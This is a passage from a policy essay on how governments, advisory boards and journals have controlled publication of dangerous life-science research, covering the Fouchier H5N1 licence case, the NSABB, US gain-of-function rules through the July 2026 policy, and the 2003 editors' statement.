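The Netherlands tested a version of the rule in 2012. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for that purpose, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. They turned to a 2009 European Union regulation on exporting dual-use items, which covered highly pathogenic H5 viruses and the technical information needed to produce them. The regulation counted sending a file outside the EU as an export. *Science* is an American journal, so Fouchier needed a licence to send it his manuscript. Enemark (2017) notes in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that no European government had ever required a scientist to get a licence before submitting a paper.

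The regulation exempted "basic scientific research", and Fouchier argued that the exemption covered his work. At first he said he was prepared to publish without a permit (Scudellari, in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov’t?*). He risked up to six years in prison, and eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and his employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether it had needed one.

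| Ruling | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| District Court of North Holland, September 2013 | The government was right to require a licence for this paper | Whether a paper in a Dutch or other EU journal would need one |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, mid-2015 | The lower court should not have heard the case, because Erasmus had received its licence and suffered no damage; the 2013 ruling was annulled | Whether the work was basic research, and whether the government could demand a licence at all |

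The first ruling rested partly on a UN Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and it implied that similar H5N1 studies would need permits in future (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). The appeal set that ruling aside without replacing it. According to Kanetake's *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, the sole ground was that the researcher had lost nothing and so lacked standing. The Dutch government nevertheless considered its approach vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher who read both judgments, told The Trench that most people assumed the licence rule still applied, and that anyone challenging it would have to sue before applying for a licence.

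Defenders of the classify-or-publish rule see the case as a warning about loosely written law. Officials applied an export regulation to a finished manuscript even though the regulation exempts basic research, and nearly four years after the Malta talk, no ruling still in force had settled whether they could. But the case also exposes a weakness in the rule itself, because NSDD-189 depends on a line between fundamental research and product development, much as the EU exemption depends on the word "basic". Van der Bruggen observed that Fouchier called his work fundamental when the licence was at issue and at other times described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Both descriptions were reasonable, so the category is a poor one for the law to rely on so heavily.

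### Where the rule fits badly

Governments built classification to protect their own secrets, and it suits university biology poorly. A classified H5N1 paper would have been closed to everyone without authorization, including health officials in Indonesia and Vietnam, whose countries had supplied the viruses. The decision also comes too early, because under the directive an agency makes it before the award, when nobody may know that the experiment will work. The Congressional Research Service noticed as early as 2006 that the publications causing alarm fell outside the fields that classification and export control had traditionally covered.

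Defenders can reply that the bluntness of classification makes it safer, because officials will use it only when they must, and for routine science that is a fair point. In the rare dangerous case, however, an agency that finds classification unusable has no lawful alternative but to let the paper appear, and the events of 2011 suggest that it will make an informal request instead. The Corson panel's gray area, with its written conditions, fixed review period and regular record of restrictions, would have given the government a more accountable way to make such a request.

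The directive does not apply to private AI laboratories, because it covers federally funded work and excludes proprietary research, which owners ordinarily restrict. A company may therefore publish or withhold its model weights for any reason. Supporters of the rule can still insist that the state act through legislation when it wants to restrict private research. Precedents include the Atomic Energy Act, which controls information about nuclear weapons, and the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government keep patent applications secret. A statute of that kind would protect a company from private pressure by officials. It would not help outsiders if the company broke its own openness pledge and cited safety as the reason, because the rule restrains only the government.

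The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can end a delay but cannot take back a release. Supporters of the view reply that delay also does harm, and that temporary secrecy tends to last. Their reply is stronger when someone can repair the weakness that a publication reveals. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, so disclosure after a short warning usually helps the defense. By contrast, some viruses still have no vaccine after decades of work. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to benefit less from disclosure than computer security does.

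Open weights add a difficulty that the Corson panel did not face. The panel worried less about published findings than about know-how, which people pass on by working together for a long time in the same laboratory. A reader of a physics paper still had to learn how to build the device, whereas a downloaded model is already trained and ready to run. *Beyond the Binary* warns that users can strip out its safeguards with little cost or effort.

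## The view that an expert board should weigh each case

Supporters of this view want a standing board of scientists and security experts to read each worrying result, compare its benefits with its risks, and recommend how to release it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is the main trial of this approach. Supporters think most hard cases need a measure such as a six-month delay or the removal of one table. A government that follows NSDD-189 can only classify a result or leave it alone, so it cannot ask for either.

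### Why a board, and why a standing one

A virologist can judge whether a method would work but probably doesn't know which hostile groups are looking for one, and an intelligence officer has the opposite problem. The NSABB brought both kinds of expert together with officials from the agencies that fund life-science research.

A board that judges each case separately can also consider differences that a general rule would miss. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments fell into the same classes on the Fink report's list, so a rule based on those classes would have treated them alike. But Kawaoka had put a single altered H5N1 gene into a less dangerous flu virus, and in March 2012 the board cleared his paper unanimously while splitting 12 to 6 over Fouchier's.

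A permanent board can ask the same questions about every paper. Keim's slide presentation *Communication of Dual Use Research* contrasted "systematic and comprehensive evaluation" with "I'll know it when I see it". Keim expected shared guidance to make decisions more consistent and to show the public that scientists took security seriously.

Scientists also had reason to want a board as a defense against government regulation. In 2003 Parney Albright of the Department of Homeland Security warned them to devise a process before the public demanded that the government do it. When critics accused the board of censorship over H5N1, Keim replied that most of its work had been "to push back against harsher regulations". Scientific American reported in *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that the government had by then asked the board to review only six papers in more than six years.

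The board might have eased disputes like one that arose just before its first meeting. Two researchers had modeled the effects of putting botulinum toxin into the milk supply, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper. Shea (2007) told Congress in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* that the journal delayed the paper, then published it over the objections of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The government had not funded the work, and no outside body was available to judge between the department and the journal.

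### The 2007 framework

In June 2007 the board issued its *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research*, which included a method for deciding how to communicate a sensitive result. The board wrote it for researchers, institutions and journals as well as for its own use. A reviewer works through five steps:

1. Describe the information and establish how much of it is new.
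2. Identify the risks. Could someone directly misuse the information to harm people, crops, animals or the environment? Does it expose a weakness in public-health defenses? How soon could the harm come, and how might the public misunderstand the work?
3. Identify the benefits to public health and to science, and how soon they could come.
4. Decide whether the benefits of communicating the information outweigh the risks, taking both time frames into account.
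5. Recommend what to communicate, when, and to whom.

The last step offers several choices, and a reviewer can combine them.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Content | publish as written; add context, such as the public-health purpose; remove or change some details |
| Timing | publish now; wait until a stated condition makes the information less dangerous |
| Distribution | no limit; only people who need to know |

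The reviewer's most restrictive option is to recommend against communicating the result at all. The board's November 2011 advice on H5N1 combined two intermediate restrictions, removing details and limiting who could have them.

Under this method, reviewers know what to consider but have no scale for measuring it. Two careful reviewers could answer every question in the second and third steps the same way and still disagree at the fourth.

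Most results would never have reached the board, because the framework relied on investigators to check their own projects, possibly with help from their institutions' biosafety committees. Shea said the advantage was that many people would share the work and no federal agency would become a bottleneck. Critics answered that researchers and their institutions want their projects to succeed and so may not notice the dangers. They also pointed out that compliance with existing voluntary guidelines had been uneven. Defining dual-use research was also a problem, because a broad definition would give volunteer committees too many proposals to review carefully, while a narrow one would let dangerous work through.

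### The 1918 influenza papers

The board faced its first test in 2005, before it had a framework. One team had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which may have killed more than 20 million people, and submitted its paper to *Science*. A companion paper in *Nature* gave the sequences of the virus's last three gene segments. *Science* had already consulted the directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), and both thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, then insisted at the last minute that the board examine the work.

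NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* dates the review to September 2005, within three months of the board's first meeting. The papers came out on 6 and 7 October, at most five weeks after the review began. In 2011 the board took longer than that to make its first recommendation about H5N1.

The members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. They requested no cuts, but asked the authors to explain the public-health benefits and *Science* to print an editorial on the security implications. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote the editorial and argued that the process could reassure the public because government agencies, scientists and journals had all taken part.

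Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, criticized the board's involvement as an "11th-hour intervention" by the secretary's office. He wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had objected, unless the government classified it. He was applying the rule in NSDD-189. Kennedy also thought the board should write general principles rather than review individual papers. Shea noted that the board's charter also gave it the job of reviewing individual papers, at least for experiments that were novel or especially complex.

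The board's unanimous approval did not show whether anyone would have obeyed a refusal. Kennedy had said that he wouldn't, and even if he had changed his mind, *Nature* is a British journal and could have published the companion paper anyway. Several of the authors worked for the federal government, so officials could have consulted the board much earlier. Keim came to regret the decision and told *Nature* that a different one would have affected policy. The 1918 work had raised many of the same issues as the H5N1 manuscripts that arrived six years later, so the board had a chance to settle them in 2005.

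### Who controls the board

The health secretary appoints the voting members and names the chair. HHS (2005) announced the first 24 members, and the original charter barred federal employees from voting. Under the April 2024 charter, members serve overlapping terms of up to four years and can stay on until a successor arrives. That charter has no provision for removing a member.

In July 2014 eleven of the board's 23 voting members learned from an email, sent on a Sunday night, that they were no longer needed. They were the last founding members and included Keim, Osterholm, Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan. The board had not met since November 2012. Begley and Morgan of Reuters noted that the email went out two days after health officials released details of an investigation into a laboratory accident, during what the reporters called the worst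 US biosafety crisis in years.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) described the change as routine rotation. CIDRAP, which Osterholm directs, reported in *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* that it was not entirely unexpected, though some departing members found the timing strange. Keim told *Science*'s news service, "We had no inkling it was going to happen this way" (quoted in Avian Flu Diary, 2014). Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today’s Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) regretted the loss of experience but doubted that it mattered much, because the government had effectively sidelined the board after the H5N1 dispute.

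Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had criticized the end of the H5N1 moratorium, told reporters there could be "no serious doubt" that NIH wanted to eliminate review of gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens. A former board member said NIH had narrowed the board's responsibilities and had not followed up members' requests to study contentious issues, according to Lincoln Daily News. Later events count against Ebright's account of NIH's motive. In October 2014 the White House began a formal review of gain-of-function research and made the NSABB its official adviser, and the board met twice that autumn. However, the replacement members did that work without any of the founding members.

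The episode does show how easily a government can change an advisory board, and long, staggered terms may not prevent it. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of a different body, the National Science Board, by email and without explanation, although they had six-year terms (Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*).

NIH also controls much of the board's routine. Under the 2024 charter, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, and may adjourn a meeting in the public interest. Those powers matter because the choice of speakers and papers can influence a vote, and Osterholm complained that the presentations in March 2012 had been one-sided. The board's estimated yearly cost is $147,127, plus a fifth of one staff member's time.

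The full board normally meets in public, but the health secretary can close a meeting at the NIH employee's request, which keeps the public from watching the votes. Smaller working groups, which draft the reports, have met in closed session from the start. NIH's posted list of the board's meetings goes back to 2005 but omits the closed session of March 2012, when the board took its best-known votes. Some secrecy is unavoidable when members have to read the dangerous details, but it means outsiders can judge the board's reasoning only from the summary it chooses to publish.

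The most awkward part of the design is that NIH manages the board while funding some of its members and much of the research it reviews. In the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, Imperiale admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending the agency, but said he followed his conscience in favoring publication of both papers. Fauci, who directed NIAID and sat on the board without a vote, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". The board's record gives him some support, because in November 2011 its members unanimously opposed full publication of two studies that NIH had funded.

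### Objections, and what board members reply

The board's members mostly agree with their critics about timing. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said nobody wanted to discuss such issues "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By that point the scientists have done the experiment, colleagues have heard about it, and a career may depend on the paper. Members can fairly reply that they asked for earlier review in 2007 and the government did not act, but in saying so they concede that a board which sees only finished manuscripts comes in too late.

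The lack of an agreed measure is harder to fix. In March 2012, Relman saw no new data that made Fouchier's virus seem less dangerous, while twelve colleagues with the same manuscript voted to publish. Keim said that even those twelve were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. Osterholm stressed precaution because "you can't unring a bell", but that is true of every publication, so it doesn't help a board decide which ones to stop. A defender of the board could reply that an editor or official would face the same uncertainty with less expertise. That is a good reason to consult a board, but a weaker reason to treat a divided vote as decisive.

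Critics also object that the members come from the field under review. Keim had the same worry about self-interest in the federal policy of March 2012, which did not require review by disinterested parties. He wanted decisions made "in the open with input from different segments of our society". The NSABB only partly met that standard. It had members from law and national security, but it deliberated on H5N1 in private and was an American body advising on viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam.

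Because the board's advice is not binding, scientists may speak more freely to it than they would to a regulator. Both journals held the H5N1 papers while they considered the advice, but the board could not have stopped them from publishing sooner.

### The board in 2025 and 2026

The NSABB still formally existed in September 2026. Its charter calls for about three meetings a year, but NIH lists only five from 2018 through 2025, and none in 2025. The five remaining voting members were a university research administrator, a safety manager at a biotechnology company, a biomedical engineer, a hospital specialist in dangerous pathogens and a retired immunologist. A quorum is a majority of the appointed members, so three people could form one. The non-voting members included Jeffery Taubenberger, NIAID's acting director, who co-wrote the 1918 papers.

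The charter was due to expire in April 2026 unless the government renewed it. NIH's website still showed the 2024 text in September, with no notice of renewal or closure. The charter cites a federal statute that requires the board, so the government probably still has a legal duty to maintain one even if the charter has lapsed.

The board's duties have changed too. Its 2004 charter included guidance on specific experiments. The 2024 charter emphasizes policies and frameworks, although the health secretary can still refer other matters to the board. Its most recent assignment concerns AI models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The government asked for advice on how to test such models, decide whether to release them, and give access only to vetted users. NIH lists no report from that work, and the assignment was tied to the 2024 policy on dual-use research,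 which the government replaced in July 2026.

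## The view that binding rules should apply before the research is done

By the time the NSABB read the H5N1 manuscripts, the altered viruses already existed and NIH could no longer refuse to fund the work. Supporters of the third view conclude that the worst time to decide is after the manuscript is finished. They want binding rules that apply when scientists request funding, while they can still easily change or drop an experiment.

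An early decision can also prevent accidents, whereas an editor who rejects a paper can't stop a virus from escaping a laboratory. From 2014 onward, the fear of an escape shaped US policy at least as much as the fear of misuse. Writing a rule in advance also makes it harder for officials to favor or punish a particular laboratory, because they don't yet know which one will produce the next alarming result.

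Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) called for a "policy reset" in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*. Their co-authors included David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments.

The main difficulty is predicting what an experiment will produce. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a mousepox virus they had altered to make mice infertile had instead killed many vaccinated mice. A reviewer reading their proposal might well have approved it. Rules also become outdated, and more precise rules may need rewriting sooner. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science, and concluded that oversight has to be flexible.

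### From the H5N1 dispute to the funding pause

The March 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) moved the first review to the funding stage. Federal agencies had to search the projects they funded or were considering for seven kinds of experiment on a short list of agents. When an agency found one, it worked out a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the work, or withhold funding.

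According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the government released two more documents in February 2013. One set conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's, including an expectation that the results would be "broadly shared" for the benefit of global health. The other was a draft policy for universities and other research institutions, which the government opened to public comment for 60 days. The final version appeared in September 2014 and took effect a year later. It required scientists to check whether their work included any of the listed experiments and institutions to maintain a committee to review those experiments, so the funding agency no longer made the first judgment alone.

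Both DURC policies depended on the same list of agents, which omitted the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. On 17 October, the White House went beyond that list and stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later allowed 10 to continue.

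NIH staff decided which proposals the pause covered. In mid-2016 an informal NIH committee debated whether coronavirus experiments planned at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny and let them go ahead, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The account points to a weakness in any rule that applies at funding, because the agency that wants to support a project may also decide whether the rule covers it. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of NIH, and its account does not show that the experiments caused any harm.

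### The 2016 report and the 2017 framework

The NSABB spent much of the pause working out what should replace it. NIH commissioned a study of risks and benefits, about 1,000 pages long, and the National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the board reported that most gain-of-function research needed no new oversight. It recommended a special review before funding for the small subset of experiments likely to produce a pathogen that would both spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It also concluded that some studies should not go ahead, because their benefits could not justify their risks.

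The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned this advice into guidance on 9 January 2017, eleven days before Barack Obama left office. That December, under Donald Trump, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a matching procedure, known as P3CO for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", and NIH lifted the pause. According to The Verge (2017), the procedure added a review by a multidisciplinary group within HHS, and NIH director Francis Collins defended the research as important for developing countermeasures against fast-evolving pathogens.

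The condition about publication also changed. In 2013 officials expected the results of approved H5N1 work to be "broadly shared", but under the 2017 framework they expected results to be "responsibly communicated", in line with any terms attached to the funding. Few people noticed that this amended an openness pledge.

HHS did not name the reviewers, and only a handful of projects reached them. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that scientists whose work might fall under the rules described the system as slow, opaque and restrictive, and said that changing policies had delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. Advocates of tighter control also complained about the secrecy, because they suspected that too little work was getting a proper review and had no way to check.

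### The 2023 advice and the 2024 policy

Covid-19 exposed a gap in the P3CO definition, which covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spread so widely that it devastated the world. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the board's draft advice would extend review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates, and that it was also considering software that might reveal how to make a pathogen spread faster. Lipsitch thought the draft made important advances but left "a lot of things unaddressed".

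NSABB (2023) found that the existing policy, P3CO, could overlook some research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and gave scientists and their institutions too small a role in spotting risky work. The board wanted reviewers to consider what an experiment might produce, whatever method the scientists used. It thought the extra review was generally sound but needed clearer instructions.

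The White House asked for public comments in 2023 and issued a new policy in May 2024. According to OSTP, the policy superseded the 2012 and 2014 DURC policies and the P3CO guidance. It sorted risky work into two categories. Category 1 covered a wider range of dual-use experiments, which the institution and the funding agency had to review. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which also needed review by the federal department. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules covered more studies than before but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

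Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects it reviewed. Institutions had a year to prepare, during which COGR and a biosafety association questioned federal officials about the requirements. Institutions were especially eager to see the plans of NIH, which funds most of the research the policy covered.

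### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* of 7 May that it would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In its June *Implementation Update* (2025), it told grant holders how it would terminate or suspend existing work, and in July it suspended 40 projects. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research attacked the list of projects because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*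 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Officials also halted some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The order's deadline passed on 2 September 2025 with no replacement policy. OSTP's text is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the White House released it on 28 July. Meanwhile, the suspension remained in force.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

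The US Government policy prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or other interventions, or helping it evade detection;
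4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing the hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear that such organisms could threaten all life on Earth.

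The policy has no list of agents. A routine experiment that selects drug-resistant bacteria in a dish could produce the third outcome, so the policy relies almost entirely on the second condition to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Yet it defines significant negative consequences largely as "substantially negative" ones, with examples such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Under the policy, these consequences could also include an information hazard, so an experiment might lose its funding because of what people could learn from the results, even if the virus never left the laboratory.

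The prohibition is also less absolute than it looks. The opening section describes work that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the possible benefit of new medical countermeasures against the harm. If reviewers apply the footnote, they will make the same case-by-case comparison that divided the NSABB in 2012.

### How the review works

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of the seven outcomes together with significant harm. Work falls into this category only if experts think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. The government may fund such work after review.

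Scientists first attest in writing whether their proposal falls into either category. If it may, they and a committee at their institution compare its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Once an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the scientists and the committee also write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The agency sends these to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. An expedited review, for emergencies or work critical to national security, should take no more than 30 days.

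The review body is supposed to establish that a project does not fall under the ban. It must publicly report its recommendations every year, with sensitive details removed, which would be an improvement on P3CO. Its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But research funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and the funding agency still makes the final decision, so "independent" means separate from the program that wants to support the project, not from the government.

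The body may also randomly audit up to 25 percent of each year's negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their work raises no concern. These audits address the weakness of self-reporting, but 25 percent is a ceiling, and the body could audit none. Scientists or institutions that break the rules may lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a false certification could lead to a fraud case.

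Scientists who unexpectedly find themselves doing prohibited work must stop at once and notify their institution and funding agency within 24 hours. They can face the same penalties for failing to recognize the problem. That gives them a reason to report doubtful cases, but also to avoid any subject where one might arise.

Under the rules, institutions that receive federal life-science money must also report related work they fund from other sources. The policy only encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require legislation. Federal agencies may not fund life-science research in countries of concern, and they must check that oversight in other foreign countries meets US standards.

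Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves one of the foreign people or institutions on the government's list of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new pathogen, but the ban applies only when a proposal includes plans to make it. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* noted that the policy does not prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI. A model that can design a dangerous virus may therefore be built and released without this review, even though making the virus with federal money would require review or be forbidden.

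### The publication clause

Journals have no binding duties under the policy. They "should consider" setting up review procedures for papers on potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" more stringent review than usual. Authors must describe their precautions, any information-related conditions of their funding, and the status of their institution's review, but only if the journal tells them to identify such research in their cover letters.

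The stronger control over publication comes from the funding terms. A risk-reduction plan may include telling journal publishers about the work before submission and "other information sharing management". Scientists must follow that plan once the government funds the project. An agency could therefore negotiate limits on communication before the experiment begins, when the scientists still need its money and no editor is involved. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of research, which is a broad enough duty to raise questions about publishing some papers.

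The 2026 policy never mentions NSDD-189, so it does not explain how a limit in a grant agreement would fit with that directive. The government can argue that scientists accept the limit voluntarily, though a laboratory that depends on NIH funding may feel it has little choice.

Moving control to the funding stage lets the government keep its general promise of openness by preventing the results that would test it. The policy still emphasizes the importance of sharing research. Had it applied earlier, reviewers might have refused federal money for Fouchier's experiments under the fourth and fifth outcomes, and for the 1918 virus reconstruction under the seventh. If they had, the public would have had no papers to argue over. It would also have been much harder for the public to see what had been lost, because a rejected proposal produces no paper whose missing methods other scientists could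 notice.

Rules applied at the funding stage can't cover every case, however. They would not have stopped the part of Fouchier's research that NIH did not fund. A company that pays for its own AI research has no outside funder to impose conditions on it. And when a federally funded experiment produces an unexpectedly dangerous result, the 2026 policy stops the work but has no procedure for deciding what to publish from the data already collected. Researchers and editors would then face much the same problem as in 2011.

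### Reception of the new policy

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must monitor risks, and that the government should hold scientists, institutions and funders accountable. HHS also praised the policy. Healthcare consultant Vangie Dennis saw it as an effort to reduce risk while still supporting science, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

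The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories were so broad that shutting the research down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step toward holding the rest of the world to US standards. Within the United States, he preferred investing in safer facilities and training.

Some of the strongest advocates of regulation were also uneasy. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch had cautiously supported the executive order in 2025, while other experts called its wording vague and overly broad. After reading the policy, he thought the government could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity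 expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious disease.

Lipsitch's complaint weakens the case for binding rules more than Gronvall's, which concerns the government's motive, something outsiders can't easily establish. Researchers were supposed to gain predictability in exchange for accepting tighter control, but Lipsitch, an expert who favors control, could not predict what this policy would forbid. The 2025 suspensions give his worry some support, because officials had already applied a similar definition to tuberculosis research. Clear guidance from the agencies could still fix much of the uncertainty.

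### Whether the system existed by December 2026

Agencies had 90 days from 20 July, until 18 October, to establish the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance for institutions. The policy is inconsistent about the second deadline, since its opening section gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue implementation guidance.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed the shorter deadlines and said flagged projects would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body existed. UCLA (2026) told its researchers they did not need to act immediately. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still had the policy on its watchlist. It recorded no NIH guidance for it and described the flagged research as paused.

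That list stops a day before the guidance was due, so it doesn't show whether NIH met the deadline. At the start of December there was no public sign of either the guidance or the review body, and the new system was probably not yet operating. By then the projects suspended in July 2025 had waited about 17 months for a procedure that could clear them.

### The changes judged as procedure

| Change | Public comment beforehand | Published reasons | End date | Survived a change of president? |
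|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 DURC policy | None known | Brief | None | Yes |
| 2014 institutional policy | Yes, on a 2013 draft | Yes | None | Yes |
| October 2014 pause | None known | Brief | Until a new policy was ready | Yes |
| 2017 P3CO framework | Yes, through the NSABB's inquiry | Yes, at length | None | Yes |
| May 2024 policy | Yes, in 2023 | Yes | None | No |
| 2025 order and suspensions | None known | Brief | Until guidance and a review body exist | Not yet tested |
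| July 2026 policy | None known | General aims | None, but review at least every four years | Not yet tested |

The 2017 framework was the most carefully prepared. The government stopped the disputed work, commissioned an analysis, let outsiders challenge the board's reasoning, and then replaced the pause with a standing rule. The main fault was that HHS applied the rule largely out of public view. The 2026 policy promises more reporting, but the public apparently had no draft to comment on. NIH handled its general biosafety rules differently that same summer. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public two months to respond to a draft, and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* records six regional listening sessions and more than two hundred earlier comments. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked what gap the new review body would fill and "who chooses who sits at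 the table".

Consultation did not guarantee that a rule would last. The 2012 policy began without a public draft and remained in use under three presidents. The government consulted on the 2024 policy, then ordered its replacement the day before it took effect. All these rules bound scientists through their funding, but a new president could replace them without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists options that include bills to create an independent federal review or ban federal funding outright. A statute would be harder for a president to discard, but also harder to correct if its definitions were wrong.

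## The view that the journal or developer holding the result should decide

Where no grant conditions apply, the journal or developer holding a result already decides whether to share it. Supporters of this view think the holder should make that decision. An editor or developer has read the whole manuscript or run the whole model, and few outsiders understand it as well. Editors and developers can also act within days. They make the decision under their own names, so authors, customers and the public know whom to blame if it goes wrong.

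### The journal editors' statement of 2003

After the attacks of 2001, the American Society for Microbiology urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers, scientists and security officials together. They met on 9 January 2003. The next day journal editors, joined by scientists and government officials, held a separate meeting that led to the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The signers included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as well as Gerald Fink, whose committee was then preparing its own report.

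The signers affirmed that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. They also recognized that an editor may sometimes conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", in which case the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it. This exception amended their openness pledge but left full publication as the default. The signers gave no criteria for using the new power. Nearly all of them thought some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, but they admitted they could not yet specify it "with lists or definitions".

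The editors were under pressure from the government. Campbell (2005), in *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, a presentation to the first meeting of the NSABB, recalled that officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security had attended and wanted scientists to regulate themselves, and that possible action by Congress was a major concern. Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, reported that some people saw the editors' statement as an attempt to head off heavy-handed regulation. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow complained that the editors had not defined what they would withhold, and the Public Library of Science, an open-access publisher, opposed censorship altogether.

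*Nature* then recruited advisers with defense connections, including scientists at US national laboratories and at Porton Down, Britain's military research site. A small group of senior editors shared every concern with one another and decided whether to seek advice. Campbell thought a checklist would miss risks that nobody had foreseen, so the journal asked advisers whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons. It kept their names and advice confidential, as it does for other referees.

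By mid-2005 the American Society for Microbiology's journals had reviewed more than 500 manuscripts on closely regulated pathogens and toxins, and had withheld none. The *Nature* journals had sent several papers to security advisers but had not changed any decisions as a result. Dangerous manuscripts may have been rare, or editors may have been reluctant to refuse good papers. Outsiders could not tell which, because the reviews were private. Campbell acknowledged concern about their lack of "transparency and democratic accountability".

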